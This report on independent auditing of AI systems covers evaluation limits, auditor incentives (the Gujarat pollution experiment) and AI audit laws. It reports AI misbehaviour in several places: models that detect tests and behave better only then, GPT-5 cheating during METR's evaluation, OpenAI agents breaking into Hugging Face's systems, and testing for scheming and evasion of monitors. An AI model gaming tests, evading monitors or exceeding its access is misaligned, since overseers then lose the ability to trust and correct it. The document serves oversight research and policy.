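Testers cannot realistically run enough trials to directly measure the risk of a catastrophe that should happen less than once in a century. Instead, they examine whether a model has the skills to cause one and whether its safeguards hold up under attack. They then have to infer the risk from those results, and they cannot use the 3/*n* rule to check that inference.

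### Unrepresentative tests and outdated results

Even thirty thousand trials show little about how a system will perform in use if the trials differ from the tasks it will actually do. The second version of Epic's model scored 0.82 in one setting and 0.92 in another, so a hospital cannot assume that a score measured elsewhere will apply to its own setting.

Questions from public tests can also end up in a model's training data, so the model may have learned the answers without the skill. *Position: Benchmarking is Broken* criticises this and the practice of developers reporting only their better results. It proposes that testers keep the questions secret, supervise the test, replace questions regularly and publish them only later. This should help against cheating and memorisation, but secret questions can still differ from real use as much as public ones do.

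A check can also work as designed but measure the wrong thing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an operator of web verification services that compared 298 pages before and after their content changed. In 294 cases the number of bytes stayed the same, so a checker that compared only file sizes would have missed those changes. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to state with each record whether the observation was complete, which cases it came from and what they left out.

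Even a representative test soon goes out of date. The 2021 result for Epic's first version is little help in judging the second, and because the second version learns from local data, each hospital in effect runs a slightly different model. Results go out of date faster at AI companies. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July 2026, and METR's review of its research section appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after that period ended. Leading developers release new models so often that the model under review was probably no longer the company's best by then. METR dealt with this by publishing its October assessment on the same day, but that assessment will also go out of date.

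A test before public release can also come too late. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that AI companies use their newest models internally before launch, and that some recent serious incidents involved models that had not yet been released to the public. They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who would answer without AI assistance, to see whether they understand it. If nobody on the team could explain the work, development that depends on it would stop. The audit would take place while the company was still building the model, but it would not show whether the model is safe, and nobody has yet shown that such audits reduce harm.

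### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if something in its instructions suggests a test, whereas a conventional lending model gives the same answer to the same file whether or not it is being tested. Trials of a language model may therefore not reflect real use, and running more of them does not fix this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks, detects nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. In 3,000 trials, a validator would expect to see about three failures instead of 30, a tenth of the true rate, and would see none if the model detected every test.

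Models could already distinguish tests from real use to some extent in 2025. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), showed several models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the best, told them apart with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model must be able to recognise a test to behave differently in one, but recognising it doesn't mean the model will do so. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists as a limitation that models' awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe".

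Testers have some ways to check whether results are misleading. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR used AI to search the model's written reasoning for signs that it was holding back. METR judged it unlikely that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming, though it found many cases of the model cheating (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether anything might make the results misleading. But the AI Security Institute has since warned that the visible reasoning of the most advanced models is becoming a less reliable guide. A checklist also depends on the developer knowing the answers and giving them honestly. After reviewing the *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, its first Anthropic case, METR cautioned that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

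Another response is to test a model in conditions it cannot distinguish from ordinary work. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the laboratory emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. For an AI model, the equivalent would be to replay real tasks or examine a sample of its actual use, which raises privacy questions and needs more access than most outsiders have.

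### Whether the methods are mature enough to require

The methods for testing systems that predict observable outcomes are old and well understood. Wong and colleagues used hospital records and standard statistics. A bank's validators could do much the same with repayment records, though they would have none for applicants the bank refused. They would still have to argue about how to define the outcome, as the sepsis researchers do, but a standard could require them to state their definition and test more than one.

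Methods for the most capable general-purpose models are much less settled. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 17% in risk analysis and evaluation. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 39% in that area, compared with 75% in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may be able to borrow their governance from older industries but still have to invent parts of their risk analysis. The scores measure written commitments, so actual testing could be better or worse.

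The difficulty may be growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's capability update for late 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom feared that as a red line becomes more concrete, it becomes less relevant to the risk it is meant to limit. US bank supervisors, who are among the most experienced at validating models, left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance.

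METR's work at Anthropic helps the case against a mandate. METR had about 11 weeks and unusually good access, but its team still would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3. If the law had required Anthropic to stop at 2, that evidence could not have shown whether the company had broken the law. The verdict would have depended on the method chosen, since reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Naming one method in law would also encourage companies to train for the test.

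Supporters of independent validation can answer that developers already rely on the same immature methods when they release models. A test too weak to support an outsider's finding is also too weak to support the developer's assurance, and the developer has more to gain from a favourable reading. Immature methods also find real faults. CAISI, for example, took over a user's session even though the science of AI agents is not settled. To learn how often internal and outside testers miss the same faults, someone would have to plant faults for both to find, and few companies have a reason to pay for that.

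The supporters' answer is a convincing case for requiring outsiders to look for faults, report what they find and state how uncertain their findings are. It does not justify a pass mark for catastrophic risk, because no current test could reliably distinguish a model just above the mark from one just below it. In lending, hiring and medical prediction, validators can compare predictions with outcomes or error rates between groups, so a standard could reasonably require both a test and a minimum result.

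## Whether validators stay independent of the companies they test

A validator who finds a serious fault may lose the client by reporting it. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where pollution auditors filed far fewer false reports once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them. AI companies still mostly choose their own outside assessors and keep some control over what those assessors publish.

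### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied a system that Gujarat's High Court had set up in 1996. Each year, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private firm to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But the factories chose and paid the auditors.

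Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly $800, so many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half continued as before. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat readings.

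Late in the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some of the factories that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported 7% of factories above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. The auditors seem to have chosen figures that would pass without attracting attention.

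Across all pollutants, the share of readings these auditors reported as within the limits was 29 percentage points higher than the share the back-checks found. Under the new arrangement, that gap shrank by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more violations at the factories where the researchers had assigned them, so the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest firms.

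Factories under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mainly because the worst polluters had cut their discharges into water. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations. A factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, compared with more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit.

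Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and, very tentatively, the benefits at $7,300. They could not separate the effects of the changes, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment was too short to show whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors. Roughly three in ten factories filed no audit in a given year under either arrangement, so better incentives for auditors did not stop companies from avoiding audits.

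### Why one change might not be enough

Suppose the software company behind the invented bank's lending system hires a validation firm every year for $300,000, of which $60,000 is profit. If an unfavourable report would lose the firm the next four years of work, reporting honestly would cost it $240,000 in profit. Suppose a false report, if exposed, would cost it $2 million in other business. With a 1% chance of exposure, the expected penalty is $20,000, so a dishonest firm would gain by lying. The chance of exposure has to exceed 12% before lying becomes unprofitable. A regulator that repeated one in five validations and recognised three-quarters of the false reports it checked would have a 15% chance of exposing any given false report.

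If the regulator instead assigned the firm and fixed its fee, the firm would no longer lose those four years of work by reporting honestly. But without back-checks, it could take the fee and skip the tests, or accept a bribe. With back-checks but no assignment, it would still have a reason to be as lenient as it safely could. Duflo and colleagues make much the same argument for combining the measures.

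### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat method would suit everyday systems well. A second validator could run the same 3,000 loan files through the same version of the lending system and should get the same recommendations. This comparison would be more reliable than the one in Gujarat, where a factory's emissions could change in the ten days or so between an audit and a back-check. A price below what the tests should cost could also be a useful warning sign, since the firm may not be running them.

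Gujarat's pollution audit scheme would be harder to use on the most capable general-purpose models. Pollution auditors can take a reading with an instrument and compare it with a legal limit, but two careful assessors can disagree widely on a question as uncertain as Anthropic's acceleration. Paying one to match the other would mostly reward copying the other's method, including its mistakes. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified firms. Gujarat had 42 working in the first year of the experiment, many more than could currently test a frontier model in depth.

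The misconduct may differ too. Many of the auditors in Gujarat appear to have made up their readings. An AI evaluator at a nonprofit may have taken the job out of concern about AI, and seems more likely to give a company the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is ambiguous than to make up results.

### Accountants and credit raters

Research on accountants suggests that such leniency can be unconscious. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman, Loewenstein, Moore and others, who argue that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. Fines would do less to correct a bias that auditors don't know they have. The Gujarat experiment shows that incentives can overcome much misreporting, but not whether they can correct unconscious bias, because auditors who invent a reading presumably know they are doing it.

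Two studies of credit ratings, which Duflo and colleagues also cite, are consistent with the Gujarat results. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at a single rating agency and found that the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more commercially minded team that issued the ratings. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, so other differences could have contributed to the results. The first study gives some support for using a separate internal team, since both teams had the same employer and the one further from the sales work was more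 accurate.

After accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, Congress changed how the United States supervises auditors, but companies still pay for their own audits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit board that decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. The act and later rules also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt this requirement.

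Auditors' concern for their reputations could in principle reduce the need for regulation. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors in Gujarat could charge more. They expect reputation to matter most in markets with a few large auditors, which have more to lose. But they conclude from recent US history that even in these markets, reputation doesn't reliably keep reports honest without a regulator. Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world.

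Reputation is probably a weaker check on evaluators of advanced AI. A bank eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid, but if an evaluator wrongly says that a model has a low risk of catastrophe, nothing may contradict it for years. Lawsuits have the same limitation, because someone must first suffer harm and trace it to the evaluator's mistake.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to March, when one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

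In July and August, staff from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The chief executives of both companies then promised much more access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require some redactions. Its other evaluators have less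 access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each working within an agreed scope. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is OpenAI's description of the pilot. Apollo Research has published its own account in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce has done so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

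| Assessor | Team and time | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it manages them | METR publishes; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them | Public reports, including on the limits of the work; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
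| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | Findings for OpenAI and the public; same OpenAI rights |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

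An assessment with a narrow scope can still be thorough. Apollo's team will put in roughly 100 person-weeks, compared with three person-weeks in METR's first visit to Anthropic. But assessors who are allowed to examine only an agreed question can't easily investigate evidence of other problems. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a company give assessors whatever they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should have to explain to them.

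### Redactions and delays

The companies have argued with evaluators over publication as well as access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. This fear is reasonable, since an assessor who explained in detail why a company's research had sped up could help competitors speed up theirs.

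But a company can use the same right to hide embarrassing facts. Anthropic was able to redact METR's November assessment heavily because METR had agreed that it could remove any non-public information. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and tell readers whether a finding depended heavily on redacted material. Those rights make it harder for a company to change a verdict by cutting evidence, but readers still can't check the verdict.

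Charnock and colleagues would give companies a narrower right to redact. Assessors would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep control of the text, so a company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Apollo's right to explain the conditions it worked under is also valuable, because without it readers might assume that an assessor had looked everywhere and found nothing, when it had been allowed to look in only a few places.

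A short delay makes sense if a report describes a security hole that the company has not yet fixed. A long delay could make the report much less useful, since the company may have replaced the model by then.

Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges (2026) bluntly rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. US law gives bank examiners the right to be there, so a bank that dislikes their findings cannot make them leave. Charnock and colleagues would partly address this dependence on the company by having assessors take serious or unresolved concerns to its board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency if that fails.

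### Money, friends and future access

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet it pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. One client's fees may matter little to a firm as large as Accenture, but Kalkar and colleagues describe the partnership as the start of a full-service evaluation practice. Building that new business gives Accenture a good reason to keep its best-known client happy.

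An evaluator that takes no fees can still depend on access granted by the companies it tests. METR, for example, can study a company's internal systems only if the company lets it in. It now works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and if it lost access to both, it would lose much of what makes its work valuable. Its staff can be aware of this without either company threatening them. Kalkar and colleagues say that independent evaluation currently depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

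Personal ties are another concern. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. For instance, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally count as having a conflict of interest.

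METR's disclosure doesn't show that friendship has changed any of its findings, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports. The ties are also hard to avoid in a young field, because people who understand frontier models tend to have worked or studied together. Still, readers can't tell whether METR would have been harsher on a company where its staff had no friends. Friends may also have similar ideas about which risks matter, a "monoculture" that the Center for Democracy and Technology warns about.

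Earlier cooperation can also make a validator less independent. Apollo worked with OpenAI to stress-test training meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing their own goals. It now has to examine whether OpenAI's training encourages models to resist control. That experience should help Apollo find problems, but it could also make the team slower to question methods it knows well.

Some evaluators may hope for a job at the company they are testing. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods". Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods mainly to protect trade secrets, but a rule that stops assessors from joining the company for a year or two also gives them less reason to impress its managers. However, fewer people will want to become assessors if doing so keeps them out of some of the best-paid jobs in the field.

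### Changing who pays and who chooses

A **levy** on AI companies or deployers could pay validators from a common fund, as the central pool did in Gujarat, but it is difficult to decide how much each company should contribute. Suppose the invented bank and 20 credit unions each need a $300,000 validation. The bank receives 100,000 loan applications a year and each credit union receives 2,000. A flat levy to cover the total cost would be $45 per application. Each credit union's bill would fall to $90,000, but the bank's would rise to $4.5 million. The bank would then have a strong reason to lobby for a smaller fund, which could leave every validator with too little money to do thorough work. Even with a shared fund, a company that can still choose its validator could shop for a lenient one.

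**Assignment by a regulator** keeps developers from shopping around for a validator that will pass their system. Suppose five honest firms each have a 20% chance of mistakenly passing a particular faulty system, and their mistakes are unrelated. A developer that could try them one after another and publish only a pass would get one about 67% of the time, compared with 20% if a regulator picked the firm. But the regulator has to know which firms are competent to test which systems, and a politically minded regulator could assign harsh validators to companies it disliked. A newly assigned firm also needs time to learn how a company works. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year.

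**Rotation** limits how close a validator and a company can become, and a validator who must leave soon has less future business with that company to protect. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, but auditors still filed false reports, perhaps because a lenient auditor could find other factories that wanted the same service. In frontier AI, a company might use all the qualified evaluators within a few years, and it would lose its most experienced one at each rotation.

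A **ban on consulting** for the tested company stops the company from using consulting contracts as a less visible reward for a favourable report. US law already restricts such work by financial auditors. The ban doesn't cover the validation fee, however, and small evaluators may need income from other work. Transluce, for example, offers software for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. A strict ban might make an organisation like that choose between having a company as a customer and assessing it.

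The Federation of American Scientists has called for a **clearinghouse**, which could act as an intermediary between companies and evaluators. Depending on its design, it could hold the funding for evaluations, match evaluators with companies and negotiate one set of access terms for everyone, so that a small nonprofit wouldn't have to bargain alone with OpenAI. Its main weakness is that if the companies gained influence over it, they would gain influence over every evaluator at once. It also couldn't make an unwilling company take part without some legal backing.

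**Public examiners** are the furthest from the company's control. Governments already send inspectors into nuclear plants, banks and meat plants. An AI examiner with similar legal powers would not need the company's permission to return after an unfavourable report. But a government would struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and examiners who expect to work for a company later may go easy on it. Politicians who want a domestic AI company to succeed can also put pressure on examiners.

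Public examiners can repeat a random sample of validations instead of doing every one. Suppose a country needs 1,000 validations of everyday systems a year, each taking one person ten weeks. A public body would need about 220 examiners to do them all, but only about 45 to repeat a random fifth, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The examiners would need access to the same data and the same version of each system as the first validator, and a company could refuse this unless the law required it.

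## How a requirement is designed and enforced

A legislature that wants independent validation has to decide which systems to cover, when testing happens, what the validator tests, who may do the work and what access they get. It also has to decide who sees the findings, what happens when a system fails and who can punish a company that ignores the rule. A bad decision on one of these can undermine the others. New York City required outside audits of hiring tools and set fines for employers who skipped them, but it let employers judge whether the law covered their tools, and very few published an audit.

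### Where the laws and bills stand

Illinois has the strictest AI audit law in the United States. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), California and New York already had safety laws for the largest AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require a yearly external audit. The audits start in 2028.

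California's governor signed two bills on 9 September. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a procedure for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), and expressly makes hiring one voluntary (GovBuddy, 2026). The second, AB 1405, requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters. The governor's office called the bills the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI, Ramos reports, but the state has not yet settled the criteria.

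Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, set up a voluntary pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its own risk standards.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft from June. The FRONTIER AI Act followed in July. Kalkar and colleagues describe that version as requiring IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department to assess very large frontier developers every six months. The newsletter Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the government block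 dangerous models, and none had become law by 4 December 2026.

### Which systems, and when

Illinois defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The audit requirement applies only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Revenue is easy to check and indicates who can afford an audit, but it is a poor measure of danger. A company with $400 million in revenue must publish a transparency report but doesn't need an auditor, even if its model is as capable as a larger developer's.

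The Illinois audit is also not tied to model releases. Before launching a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its own risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but the act sets no minimum for that involvement. If a company releases a model every two months, each yearly audit will cover about six models that are already out.

The June federal draft deals with this better. A large developer would need an audit every six months, and the auditor would have to file an extra report within seven days of concluding that an earlier finding no longer held. The government could also order an additional audit after a serious incident or to check whether a second auditor reached the same result. But audits would start within a year of enactment and the section would expire after three, so a developer might complete only four or five regular audits before Congress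 had to renew it.

### Compliance or adequacy

Under the Illinois act, the auditor determines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act. The developer's main duty is to write and follow a safety framework, in which it chooses its own risk thresholds. If a company promised to test each model's knowledge of biological weapons with 50 questions, the auditor would confirm that it asked them. This is verification rather than validation, because the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 50 questions are enough.

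The act may discourage ambitious promises. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, and a promise to test a model on 5,000 questions is easier to break than a promise of "appropriate testing". But the act also requires the auditor to assess internal controls in detail, and a good auditor might use that assessment to criticise a vague framework.

Under the federal draft, auditors would judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. That comes much closer to validation, but adequacy depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and might contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If it is 1 in 50, the expected loss is $20 billion and the model fails. No current test can reliably distinguish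 these probabilities. Auditors also have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept in exchange for cheaper software.

A drafter could avoid both problems by asking the auditor narrower questions. For instance, the auditor could report whether the developer's tests would have detected a specified dangerous skill, and whether outsiders could get past the safeguards within a set number of days. Officials would then decide how to respond.

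### Who qualifies

Under the Illinois act, an auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no official approves the choice beforehand. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but most of those for frontier AI have not been written yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that there is little agreement even on the key risks and how they might arise.

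California plans to check auditors before they start. An applicant for IVO status will have to show its qualifications and describe its proposed methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking account of conflicts of interest, misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to publish minimum standards for AI audits and a second, more demanding set. The enacted law instead has the agency draw on existing standards and convene working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. This approach costs less and is more flexible, but it gives companies an early say in how outside auditors will assess them.

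The federal draft would require auditors to be licensed, and applicants would have to demonstrate independence from "the artificial intelligence industry" as a whole. Read strictly, that could exclude an auditor that earns most of its income from AI companies, even if it has never worked for the one it would audit. The government would also have to revoke a licence if new technology made the auditor's methods obsolete, or if models the auditor had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The second ground for revocation would give auditors a strong reason to be careful, and perhaps to refuse difficult clients.

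The value of a licence depends on how well applicants are examined. Kalkar and colleagues report that neither criteria nor institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators exist yet. They suggest borrowing a method from forensic laboratories, where staff analyse test samples with known answers, sometimes mixed into their ordinary work without their knowledge. The same method would suit validators of lending systems. An accreditor could send ten firms a system with a planted three-point bias and accredit those that found it. Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each approval to a category of work, so that a firm approved to assess classroom tutoring software could not use that approval to assess hacking skills.

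### Access and publication

Under the Illinois act, auditors can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may restrict their notes, forbid copies and require them to read the materials on its premises. The act doesn't expressly mention interviewing staff or running the model. The federal draft extends access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as records, and any serious limit on access would have to appear in the report.

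The two texts differ more over who can read the audit report. In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and explain the redactions as far as it safely can. But the state's emergency agency and attorney general are also entitled only to a version "with redactions". Under the federal draft, officials could see everything on request, but the audit reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the audit section contains no general duty to publish them. The public could therefore learn more under the Illinois text than under the federal draft, though officials might learn less.

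Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the body that oversees independent verification organizations (IVOs), the relevant findings to each deployer, and a standard public statement to everyone else. A bank using a developer's lending system, for example, would learn how the system treated its applicants without seeing the developer's code. They also propose a neutral arbitrator with the power to make binding decisions in disputes over access. Speed would matter as much as neutrality, because a developer that disputed access for eight months would avoid most of a yearly audit.

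### What follows a failure

Under the Illinois act, a developer can still release a model after a bad audit. Only the attorney general can sue under the act. She or he can sue a developer that skips the audit, publishes false statements or breaks its own framework, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, and a thorough frontier audit might cost about as much. Skipping the audit would still not be worth the risk, because anyone can see that the report is missing from the company's website. The low fine is a bigger problem for violations that are hard to detect, such as withholding a document from the auditor.

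The federal draft would set fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a developer that refused access for 90 days could owe $90 million. But the fines in the audit section would be for failing to hire an auditor, provide access, file reports or keep records, not for receiving a bad assessment. An auditor who found that non-compliance posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the US attorney general within seven days.

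California and Connecticut use rewards instead of fines to encourage companies to volunteer for independent validation. California's SB 813 makes a completed audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, so the court can disregard a poor audit. Connecticut offers verified companies what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases. SB 813 also partly answers the software industry's worry about official endorsement by requiring the agency to state prominently that its criteria are not a recommendation of any AI system.

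The reward is worth most to companies that expect lawsuits. A voluntary scheme of this kind is therefore likely to attract makers of products that cause visible injuries, but not the makers of the lending system, because the people it harms are unlikely to sue.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has no fines or legal rewards. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

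1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without permission.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
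4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The middle two layers resemble a bank's validation team and the outside check that supporters of a mandate want. On paper, the question the auditor must answer is also better than the one in Illinois, because a company can follow its own procedures perfectly and still have controls that fail.

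The accord originally had no deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they would put the controls in place. They also committed to minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

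The companies have therefore agreed to hire auditors at least a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors will check. That could be useful if the auditors expose gaps early, but an auditor who helps write a standard becomes a less independent judge of it. Published accounts of the commitments also do not define a qualified auditor. A company could apparently choose a specialist research group, a large accounting firm or an evaluator it already pays, and meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

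The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A signatory that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and perhaps stricter legislation, since the accord acknowledges that lawmakers may eventually turn its measures into law.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best available evidence of what happens when a government makes AI audits compulsory. Since July 2023, an employer in the city that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must post a summary of the audit online and notify candidates. Fines range from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones, and each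 day counts as a separate violation.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for posted audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no automated tool, and others may have decided that the law did not apply to theirs. The city's rules made that easy to argue because they cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer could say that a recruiter looks at every application and treats the score as one factor among several. Outsiders can't check that claim, so Wright and colleagues could not tell which employers were complying and which were ignoring the law.

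The rule thus let employers use human oversight as a reason to avoid outside testing, even though reviewers in many experiments followed faulty recommendations.

A December 2025 review by New York's state comptroller found that the city's consumer and worker protection department had relied mainly on complaints to enforce the requirement, and had received only two in about two years. The department looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Complaints are a poor way to detect violations because rejected candidates rarely know whether software played a part.

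Even full compliance might have changed little. The law sets no minimum result, so an employer can publish a large gap between groups and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law. An auditor also doesn't have to test whether high scorers become good employees. A tool that picked candidates at random would be useless for hiring, but a bias audit would probably show little difference between groups.

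The table sets Local Law 144 beside the newer instruments.

| Instrument | Who must have an assessment | Main question | Who approves the assessor | Penalty for skipping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
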